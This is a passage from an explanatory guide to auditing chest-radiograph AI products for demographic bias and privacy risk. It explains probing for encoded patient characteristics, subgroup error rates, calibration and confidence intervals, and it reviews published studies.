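Pooling can also make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races, as in the earlier example of the older machine. To avoid this, the auditor should compare groups within each hospital and then combine the comparisons. Hospitals may also record ethnicity in different categories. Merging these into broader ones makes the data fit together but can hide a group entirely, so Alderman and colleagues recommend explaining every merger and keeping the original entries.

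#### Synthetic data

A generative model can produce artificial radiographs of patients who are rare in the real data. These images are cheap and raise fewer privacy concerns. Liu and colleagues also see a use for simulated data in stress tests. For example, an auditor could add a text marker to a real image and check whether the product's score changes.

Synthetic patients are a poor substitute for real ones when measuring sensitivity. A generator trained on radiographs from 20 women with a small pneumothorax can produce 2,000 variations on those images, but it cannot predict what the next real woman's radiograph will look like. If the generator and the product's backbone were trained on similar data, they may also handle the same kinds of cases badly. Synthetic patients should not count towards the 196.

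## Testing whether a model encodes patient characteristics

Before counting a product's errors, an auditor can examine the features that its backbone produces. A test of attribute encoding measures how well those features predict a characteristic such as sex or race. It requires only images and the patients' recorded characteristics, with no disease labels, so a manufacturer can run it on several backbones before choosing one. The result is easy to misread because a backbone can encode a characteristic that has no effect on the diagnosis.

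Much of the concern about encoding began when Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally cannot do this, and the researchers could not find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Predictions from one-ninth of an image were usually almost as accurate as predictions from the whole image. Networks could also predict race from filtered images that the radiologists on the team no longer recognised as radiographs.

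Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race from radiographs is not itself the important issue, and that they had not established any new disparity in performance. But they also concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. That conclusion goes further than their experiments, which showed that radiographs contain information about race. Whether a network trained to find disease keeps that information is a separate question, as is whether the information changes its diagnoses.

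### Training a probe

An auditor can find out what a backbone keeps by training a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the characteristic from the features. The simplest probe has the same form as the simplest adapter:

*r* = σ(*v* · *z* + *c*),

where *r* is the predicted probability that the patient is, say, a woman, and the weights *v* and constant *c* correspond to the adapter's *w* and *b*. The backbone stays frozen while the auditor trains *v* and *c* on some of the patients. The auditor then measures the probe's AUROC on the others. All images of one person must go on the same side of this split, or the probe may simply recognise the person.

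Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, trained probes to predict patients' sex, age and race from CheXzero's features. The AUROC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black race. Three radiologists who looked at the same 480 patients' images did only slightly better than guessing on race. CheXzero also had larger gaps in missed disease between patient groups than radiologists did, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its encoding of patient characteristics could explain this.

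A race AUROC of 0.78 means little without a baseline, though. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained race probes on four versions of the same network, using radiographs from CheXpert:

| Training of the backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
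| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Natural images only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The backbone trained on natural images had never processed a radiograph, so it cannot have learned to diagnose patients by race. Its general-purpose features contained enough information for a probe to predict race. CheXzero's score of 0.78 may be no higher than any good image model would give, although the comparison is loose because the score comes from a different dataset. An auditor should therefore run the same probe on a natural-image backbone and report both results.

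Even a result well above that baseline does not show that the adapter uses the information. Suppose a backbone produced only two features, one that measures air around the lung and one that equals 1 for women and 0 for men. A probe with *v* = (0, 1) would identify every patient's sex whichever adapter was used. An adapter with *w* = (1, 0) would ignore sex, while one with *w* = (1, −0.5) would lower every woman's score.

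Glocker and colleagues therefore describe a positive probe result as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a characteristic. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The sensitivity is perfect only if the probe is at least as flexible as the adapter, because an adapter with hidden layers can use patterns that a probe based on a weighted sum cannot detect. For a linear adapter, the manufacturer can also check directly whether it uses sex, by computing the average score difference *w* · δ between men and women who have the disease.

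### Comparing feature distributions

The other procedure compares groups without training a classifier. A backbone may produce a thousand features or more, so the auditor first summarises them with principal component analysis. This finds the direction in which the features vary most between images, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is called a mode, and each image has a position along it. In a backbone trained to detect disease, the first few modes should mostly separate sick patients from healthy ones. The auditor checks whether they also separate men from women, or one racial group from another.

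The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two groups along one mode. Let *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) be the shares of each group with a position below *x*. The test statistic is the largest difference between them at any *x*:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|.

If the distributions differ most at a value that 60% of women and 45% of men fall below, *D* is 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a *D* at least that large if the two distributions were the same.

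A *D* of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 patients in each group, as is a *D* of about 0.02 with 10,000 in each. A significant result can reflect a difference too small to matter, so the auditor should report *D* as well as the p-value. Since most audits compare several groups along several modes, the p-values also need a correction for multiple tests.

### The CXR foundation model

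In 2022, Glocker and colleagues compared only the features of the CXR foundation model between patient groups. In the 2023 version, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues also measured how well products built on those features would detect disease. They used 127,118 CheXpert radiographs from 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients, and kept 38,240 of the radiographs for testing. Their comparison model was a conventional network, pretrained on natural images and then trained in full on the CheXpert training images.

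For the feature comparison they drew 1,000 patients from each racial group, after resampling the test images to even out differences in age and in how common disease was. They then compared four pairs of groups along each of the first three modes, which mostly captured disease. The table shows how many of the three modes differed significantly for each pair:

| Groups compared | CXR foundation model | Comparison model |
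|---|---|---|
| White and Asian | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Asian and Black | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Black and White | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Male and female | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The first three modes accounted for 37% of the variation in the foundation model's features and more than 53% in the comparison model's. The foundation model's features therefore probably held more information unrelated to disease, as expected of a model meant for many tasks. Repeating the analysis with one image per patient did not change the conclusions.

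#### The effect on diagnosis

Glocker and colleagues then trained three adapters on the frozen features. One was linear, and the other two had three and five hidden layers. They measured performance with Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Guessing gives a J of 0 and a perfect product gives 1. The pneumothorax product from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, has a J of 0.70.

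For each model, they chose the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 0.20 in the whole sample and applied it to every group. They then compared each group's J with the model's average across groups. On the label "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for female patients, depending on the adapter. On pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), it was 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients. These percentages are relative, so a J 11% below an average of 0.50 would be 0.445. The comparison model had smaller disparities and performed better overall.

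J gives equal weight to missed disease and false alarms, so it can hide a difference that matters to patients. In their other 2023 study, Glocker and colleagues tested a network on MIMIC-CXR. It missed 21% of pleural effusions in Black patients and 16% in White patients, but J was almost identical for the two groups because the network raised fewer false alarms in Black patients.

The performance results give good reason to distrust products built on this backbone, but they do not show that encoding caused the gaps, because the two models differed in more than how strongly they encoded sex and race. The comparison model had learned from CheXpert images throughout, while the foundation model was frozen, which Glocker and colleagues say may partly explain the differences. The comparison model also did somewhat worse on pleural effusion in Black patients (J of 0.54, against 0.57 in White patients),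 so part of that gap probably has another source, such as faulty labels. The researchers knew too little about the pretraining data to trace the origin of the biases. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 pretraining radiographs reportedly came from India, which may have contributed to the racial differences. The study also covered only one foundation model.

### Does encoding lead to unequal errors?

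The usual argument for worrying about encoding goes as follows:

1. The backbone's features encode a patient characteristic.
2. An adapter can use the characteristic as a shortcut, predicting disease partly from who the patient is.
3. A product that uses this shortcut makes more errors in some groups than in others.

Even if all three premises are true, it does not necessarily follow that stronger encoding means larger gaps or that removing the encoding will close them. Age does show how encoding could lead to a gap. Young patients are healthy more often than old ones, so an adapter that lowers every young patient's score will usually be right, but it will also miss more of the young patients who are ill.

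The best evidence for the argument comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared many networks trained with different settings. Networks that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps between old and young patients on "no finding", with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Networks that encoded less were also often the fairest at new hospitals. But a training setting could have increased both encoding and unfairness without one causing the other, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode a characteristic without using it. They also trained whole networks, whereas a manufacturer using a frozen backbone cannot change what the backbone encodes.

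Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. Studies from 2026 cast doubt on the other two, at least as general rules.

#### Encoded but hardly used

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the second premise on six frozen backbones and 230,697 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. For each of 24 characteristics, they subtracted the part of the features that the characteristic linearly predicted, retrained a linear adapter and measured how far its AUROC fell. A large fall meant the adapter had depended on the characteristic.

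| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The adapters depended most on characteristics closely associated with the findings they were predicting. For example, heart failure often causes fluid in and around the lungs, so it is useful for predicting those findings. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding, measured by an odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in how much the adapters depended on that characteristic. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for age, which is associated with many chest findings, than for sex.

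Kim and colleagues also report that removing race barely reduced the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with the adapter weights fixed, subtracting race shifts all scores in a racial group equally. That can change the group's errors at a threshold but not its AUROC, so only the retraining could have changed the gap.

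#### Larger gaps with weaker encoding

In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger encoding of patient characteristics goes with larger performance gaps between groups. They trained adapters for eight labels on a frozen RAD-DINO backbone, also using MIMIC-CXR. One kind of adapter combined features from four of the backbone's 12 layers. A probe predicted Black race with an AUROC of 0.880 when the adapter used layers 2 to 5, and 0.951 when it used layers 9 to 12. Yet the early layers produced the largest gaps.

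This counts against using a probe to rank products by fairness. It does not refute the idea that encoding makes shortcuts possible, because even the weakest encoding was strong enough for an adapter to use. The detailed results are also less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The largest gaps occurred with the early layers and with an evenly spaced set (3, 6, 9 and 12) that encoded race almost as strongly as the late layers. Gupta and colleagues used one dataset and measured only AUROC, so they too could have missed gaps at a particular threshold. One co-author, Ben Glocker, works part-time for DeepHealth, which sells a product built on a foundation model, though he also led the critical 2023 study.

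#### Erasing the encoding

The most direct way to test the argument is to remove the encoding and see whether the gaps shrink. Askari and Golnari did this for sex, race and age in CheXpert using least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which changes the features as little as possible while making their averages the same in every group. No linear classifier can then recover the characteristic from the data used to fit the method.

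They trained adapters with one hidden layer on the original and the erased features. For each version, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with some disease whom the adapter labels as having no finding. In the table below, the age gaps are relative to patients aged 60 to 80, and the last two rows give the AUROC of a probe with a hidden layer.

| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
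|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Probe for age | 0.820 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| Probe for sex | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

For patients under 40, erasure removed about two-thirds of the gap on BiomedCLIP but only a quarter on RAD-DINO. Erasure removes only what a linear classifier can read. The probes showed that RAD-DINO's features still held much more information about age that an adapter with a hidden layer could use, which may explain the difference. Askari and Golnari did not test this explanation.

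Erasing age information reduced the age gap, which supports the whole argument. But the argument does not hold in general for other characteristics. Both backbones encoded sex more strongly than age or race, yet the gap between men and women was close to zero before and after erasure. The change in the racial gap on BiomedCLIP was too uncertain to count as an improvement.

The intervals for the age gaps rest on only three training runs. Askari and Golnari also fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test set, because they meant it as an experiment, not a finished remedy. Erasure lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO. On BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from a slightly lower underdiagnosis rate than the reference group to a slightly higher one. A manufacturer would have to weigh erasure against other repairs, such as better training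 data.

### Using an encoding test in an audit

An encoding test can help an auditor decide where to look, but only subgroup error rates show directly whether patients are worse off. The auditor should be most suspicious of a characteristic that the backbone encodes and that is associated with the disease in the adapter's training data. The manufacturer can check for that association by counting cases in each group. If 12% of older patients and 4% of younger ones have an effusion, the odds ratio is (0.12 / 0.88) / (0.04 / 0.96), or about 3.3, and the product may well learn to use age. If the odds ratio is close to 1, a high probe result is less worrying.

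If a probe as flexible as the adapter predicts a characteristic little better than chance, the adapter could make little use of that characteristic. Such results will be rare for sex or race, because a probe can partly predict race even from the features of an untrained network. A result near chance also would not show that the product is fair, because the backbone may still give small pneumothoraces in women the same features as healthy lungs.

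The test can also help explain a gap that an auditor has already found. If erasing age from the features narrows the gap, the adapter was probably using age. If the gap stays the same, the cause may be the labels, too few training examples, disease that looks different in that group, or remaining age information that a nonlinear adapter can still read.

The test requires access to the model's features. A manufacturer that rents a backbone through a programming interface usually has this access, but a hospital that receives only scores and marked images does not. The hospital can ask for the results, along with the type of probe, the number of patients and the baseline from a natural-image backbone. It should not accept these results as a substitute for error rates by subgroup.

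### Why privacy needs its own test

Features that reveal who a patient is would presumably also make it easier to find out whose images a company used for training. An attempt to find this out is called a membership inference attack. The attacker takes a patient's image they already have, sends it to the product and looks at the score. Models tend to give slightly more confident scores for images they were trained on, so the attacker compares the score with those from similar models trained with and without the image.

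The harm depends on the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well immunotherapy will work against cancer. Anyone who learns that a person's data helped train the model also learns that the person has cancer.

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of each of seven medical datasets and measured how well an attack worked on each patient. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they succeeded almost every time. Larger models were riskier. In a dermatology dataset, no patient had an attack AUROC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger pretrained one. Some disadvantaged groups also faced more risk. In an emergency department dataset, records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US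 programme for people on low incomes, were among the most exposed 1% more than twice as often as expected.

Askari and Golnari ran these attacks on the same kinds of adapters they had tested for bias. Erasing sex, race and age did not weaken the attacks, whose AUROC went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. How strongly a backbone encoded a patient's characteristics also did not predict how exposed that patient was. Any association was too small to matter in all 72 comparisons on CheXpert. Patients with unusual images or many findings were more exposed, which may help explain why Knolle and colleagues found more risk in some small groups.

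The design and training of the adapter made much more difference. On RAD-DINO, an adapter with a hidden layer gave an attack AUROC of 0.907 after 30 passes through the training data. A linear adapter gave 0.694, with slightly better diagnostic performance. Stopping the larger adapter's training after five passes also reduced the attack AUROC to 0.694, with almost no loss of accuracy. A manufacturer can therefore often reduce the risk with little or no loss of accuracy, but a bias audit would never reveal the need to do so. If the remaining risk is too high, the manufacturer can use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the model. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger privacy settings reduced the risk to individual patients.

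A privacy test should report how many patients are highly exposed and which groups they belong to, because an average can hide them. The attacks on adapters test exposure only for patients whose images the manufacturer used to train the adapter. The model developer would have to test whether someone could identify patients in the backbone's pretraining data.

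## Measuring performance group by group

To find out whether a product misses more disease in one group than in another, an auditor runs it on the test data and counts its mistakes in each group. The counting is easy, but it is harder to tell a real gap from one that arose by chance.

### Freezing the product and the threshold

Before the test, the auditor records the versions of the backbone, the adapter and the software that prepares the images. The manufacturer agrees not to change any of them until the audit is over. If the backbone runs on the developer's computers, the auditor can check for changes by sending the same few images at the start and end of the audit and comparing the scores, which should match.

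The operating threshold must come from data on patients outside the test set. A manufacturer that sets it after seeing the test results can choose one at which the gap between groups happens to be small in those patients, and the gap may be larger in others. For a finished product, the auditor uses the threshold the manufacturer ships, or every available threshold if hospitals can choose.

Researchers who test a backbone without a finished product have to set their own threshold. Askari and Golnari chose the one that maximised Youden's J in a separate set of validation patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) set it so that each model detected 80% of the validation images with the finding. The second rule is closer to how a hospital would choose, because J gives equal weight to missing a pneumothorax and raising a false alarm.

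### Counting errors and computing gaps

The hypothetical counts below are for a pneumothorax product with one radiograph per patient.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumothorax | 400 | 100 |
| Missed | 40 | 18 |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 18% |
| Patients without pneumothorax | 3,600 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 360 | 63 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 7% |

The product's miss rate is 8 percentage points higher in group B, and its false alarm rate is 3 points lower. Together, these gaps suggest that the product generally gives group B lower scores. An auditor who looked only at false alarms would conclude that it works better for group B.

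If a product reports many findings, the auditor also computes the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with disease for whom the product reports no findings. This rate can be much lower than the false-negative rate for a single disease. If the product misses a woman's pneumothorax but flags fluid around her lung, a radiologist will probably still look closely at the image. If it reports nothing, her image may go to the back of the queue. Many studies treat "no finding" as the label the model detects, so they report underdiagnosis as that label's false-positive rate.

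Askari and Golnari left a disease out of a group's average false-negative rate if fewer than 20 of the group's images showed it. With 19 such images, one extra miss raises the rate for that disease by about 5 percentage points. The cutoff is sensible for an average, but the auditor should list the diseases left out, because nobody knows how well the product detects them in that group.

The auditor should also choose the main measure in advance. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compares nine models that graded COVID-19 on the radiographs of 814 patients. The winning model was the only one without a significant gap between groups in how closely its grades agreed with the radiologists'. The runner-up had such gaps but passed the tests based on error rates. A manufacturer able to choose the measure after seeing the results could have called either model unbiased.

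### Why equal AUROCs are not enough

Lowering every score in one group can cause the model to miss more disease in that group without changing the group's AUROC. For example, suppose the scores before applying σ follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients score 2. In group B, both averages are 0.5 lower. The threshold is 1 for both groups.

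| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False-negative rate | 16% | 31% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 7% |

The average sick patient scores one standard deviation above the threshold in group A but only half a standard deviation above it in group B, so the share of sick patients who score below it is nearly twice as high in group B.

Real models often have similar AUROCs across groups but different false-positive rates. Lotfinia and colleagues trained linear adapters for 13 findings on nine frozen backbones, which gave 117 models, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Within each hospital, no model had a significant AUROC gap between racial groups. But the gap in false-positive rates was significant for 107 models in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The median difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding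 in MIMIC-CXR, and 6 in CheXpert. Pretraining a backbone on racially balanced data did not remove these gaps.

The study is less conclusive about missed disease. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between racial groups in either hospital, probably because far fewer images show a finding than do not. Some results still suggest a gap. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the models detected a median of 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients. Lotfinia and colleagues also did not show that the AUROCs were equal, since a typical AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR would have had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

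In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence on missed disease. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 CheXpert images. They defined 17 groups from recorded information such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. Sensitivity differed significantly in six groups, and AUROC in none.

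An auditor can test whether a model's scores are shifted for one group or the model is worse at recognising disease in that group. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) measures sensitivity at 95% specificity, first with a separate threshold for each group and then with one threshold for everyone. If a gap between groups appears only with the shared threshold, the scores have shifted. If it remains with separate thresholds, the model distinguishes sick from healthy patients less well in one group.

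### Checking calibration

Some products show the doctor a probability as well as a flag. Such a product is well calibrated if, among patients with a score near 0.3, about 30% have the disease. The auditor sorts each group's patients into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share who have the disease. If 45 of 100 women with scores near 0.3 have a pneumothorax, but only 30 of 100 men do, the product understates women's risk.

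The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the differences across the bands. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, warn that this error depends on sample size. In a band of ten patients who each have a 50% risk, the share who are ill will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average by chance, compared with about 1 point in a band of 1,000. A small group therefore looks badly calibrated even if the product is perfectly calibrated, so the auditor should use a version that corrects for sample size.

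A product generally cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose 20% of group A and 5% of group B have the disease. A well-calibrated product gives patients in group B lower scores because their risk is lower, but with a shared threshold it may miss a larger share of the ill patients in that group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, since even the best possible model usually performs differently in different groups. A gap does not prove the model is faulty, but the auditor should still report it because the patients the model misses go without treatment.

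### A confidence interval for the gap

In the worked example, the product missed 40 of 400 diseased patients in group A and 18 of 100 in group B. The standard error of the gap is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false-negative rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of diseased patients. This gives

√(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) = √(0.000225 + 0.001476) ≈ 0.0412.

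The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, which gives 8 ± 8.1 points, or about −0.1 to 16.1. The true gap could be zero, or group B's miss rate could be about 16 points higher than group A's. Group B accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variance, so adding patients from group A would barely narrow the interval.

With ten times as many patients and the same miss rates, the product misses 400 of 4,000 patients in one group and 180 of 1,000 in the other. The standard error shrinks by a factor of √10 to 0.0130. The interval becomes 8 ± 2.6 percentage points, or about 5.4 to 10.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

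In the smaller audit, whether the gap counts as "significant" depends on the statistical method. The first interval just includes zero. Newcombe's method, a common alternative that is more reliable in small samples, gives an interval of about 0.9 to 17.0 for the same counts, which excludes zero. An auditor who chose the method after seeing the data could therefore report the gap as significant or not. For a hospital, the two intervals mean nearly the same thing, and either should be a concern.

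### Resampling patients instead of images

The formula assumes one image per patient. Many patients in hospital archives have several, and ten images of one woman contain much less information than images of ten women. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples patients:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. The same patient can come up more than once.
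2. Include all the images of each patient drawn, as many times as the patient came up.
3. Recompute the gap.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how often treating images as independent leads an audit to find a racial gap where none exists. They randomly reassigned the recorded races among patients, so any gap between the groups could only be due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a significant gap about 5% of the time. For false-positive rates, resampling patients produced a significant gap 5.2% of the time, but treating every image as independent produced one 52% of the time.

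The bootstrap is unreliable for very small groups. If the product detects all eight diseased patients in a group, every resample also has no misses, and the interval for the false-negative rate runs from 0% to 0%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals when any of the counts is in single digits. With a prior that treats every false-negative rate as equally likely, the Bayesian interval for those eight patients runs from about 0% to 34%, which reflects the auditor's uncertainty much better.

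### When to rebalance the test set

The false-negative rate uses only patients with the disease, and the false-positive rate uses only those without it. A difference in prevalence between groups therefore does not by itself change either rate, so the auditor does not need to rebalance the test set to compare these rates across groups.

Other measures, such as the share of alerts that are correct, do depend on prevalence. The auditor should recalculate these at a common prevalence before blaming the product for a difference between groups, and at each group's real prevalence to show doctors what to expect. Comparisons between image collections need the same adjustment, since prevalence can differ widely. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, pneumothorax appeared in 8.7% of CheXpert images and 0.3% of PadChest images.

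Accuracy has this problem too. *DBT-DINO* (2025) describes a foundation model for three-dimensional mammograms that classified breast density with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.74 across ethnic groups. The researchers saw no systematic bias. But density varied between the groups, and the model was better at recognising the densest and least dense breasts than those in between. In addition, 81% of the patients were White. The result is reassuring but fairly weak evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

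Rebalancing can also show whether a gap in error rates comes from a difference in age or in some other characteristic. Suppose the patients in the worked example divide as follows:

| Diseased patients | Missed in group A | Missed in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 24 of 300 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Younger | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16 of 75 (21%) |
| All | 40 of 400 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Three-quarters of group A's patients are older. Giving group B the same age mix changes its false-negative rate to 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 21.3%, or about 11.3%. The gap falls from 8 points to 1.3, so most of it comes from the product's weakness in younger patients. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern with insurance. Within hospitals, the false-positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models, but in only 18 when they also compared patients of similar age.

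The auditor should report both figures. The age-adjusted gap helps the manufacturer find the fault, but the unadjusted gap describes what happens to group B's actual patients. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if the way patients entered the test set made it unrepresentative, the auditor has to make explicit assumptions about that process before correcting for it.

### Correcting for many comparisons

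Three common methods limit the false alarms that come from comparing many groups. Suppose five planned comparisons give the p-values in the first column. A gap counts as significant if its p-value is below the limit, subject to the rules explained under the table.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
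| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant gaps | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method tests the gaps between groups in order from the smallest p-value to the largest, relaxing the threshold after each gap that passes and stopping at the first that fails. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method uses the same order but accepts every gap up to the last one that passes its threshold, and it limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted gaps to 5%.

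To correct for multiple comparisons, Bissoto and colleagues used Bonferroni, Sutariya and Petersen used Holm, and Lotfinia and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg seems best for a safety audit, because a false alarm leads to some further testing by the manufacturer, while an overlooked gap can injure patients. Whichever method auditors use, they should also report the uncorrected interval for every planned group so that readers can judge the size of each gap.

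A related problem is that the best and worst groups can differ by chance even when a product works equally well for all of them. If the true miss rate is 15% in each of four groups, and the auditor tests 100 diseased patients from each, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 7 percentage points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of this kind exaggerate real differences because they ignore sampling error. The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing each group with a reference group named in advance, or by publishing the gap expected by chance beside the measured one.

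### Testing combined groups

Combining characteristics to study groups such as young Black women multiplies the number of comparisons and leaves fewer patients in each group. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen lets the auditor set a minimum group size and a maximum number of characteristics to combine. It then compares each combined group with patients who differ from it in all of those characteristics, such as young women with older men.

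This keeps the number of tests down but can miss a serious gap, so comparing each group with everybody else is the safer default. In the earlier example, a product misses 30% of disease in young women and older men, and 10% in young men and older women. Comparing young women with older men shows no gap. Comparing young women with everybody else shows a gap of 13 points if the groups are equally large, because the product then misses 17% of disease in the other three groups combined.

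Software can also search for groups that nobody thought to record. Bissoto and colleagues sorted their test images into 15 clusters, using the network's predictions and features from a separate model trained on images and text. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, but only from 39% to 60% across the recorded groups. The 98% figure is partly circular, because that cluster consisted mostly of images the network had flagged and so would have few misses. Its specificity was only 2%. The 10% figure is more useful, because it came from a cluster made up largely of men with a high body-mass index, whom a breakdown by sex alone would not have singled out.

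### What audits have found

#### CheXzero and radiologists

Yang and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero on about 859,000 radiographs from five collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 CheXpert images, it detected three findings with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, comparable to or better than three radiologists. But its false-negative rate differed more between groups than the radiologists' rates did on average, especially between White men and Black women.

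On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero more often labelled patients with disease as having no finding if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Among 48 PadChest findings that the model detected reasonably well, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

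The size of these gaps is much less certain than the paper implies. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, with a reported 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed that finding. If half came from each sex, the interval should extend at least 12 points either way. For findings this rare, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 5 points about half the time. For tracheostomy tubes, the reported age gap was 100 points. This means the model detected every tube in one age group and none in the other, which suggests that one of the groups had very few tubes.

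The comparison with radiologists has a similar weakness. The p-values were as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is hard to believe for 666 images. The researchers probably applied their test to the 1,000 bootstrap results instead of to patients. If so, running more resamples would have made the p-values smaller without adding evidence. The bootstrap also resampled images rather than patients. CheXzero may well be more biased than radiologists, but a larger comparison is needed to confirm this.

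#### Several foundation models compared

Two abstracts for the 2025 meeting of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) compared several backbones. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, used features from RAD-DINO, CheXagent and a Google model to classify 1.3 million radiographs as normal or abnormal. Age produced the largest gaps between groups, up to 28 points in underdiagnosis and 30 points in overdiagnosis (calling a normal image abnormal), which are too large to be due to chance in a dataset of that size. Of the two adapters tested, the one with the higher AUROC had the wider age gaps.

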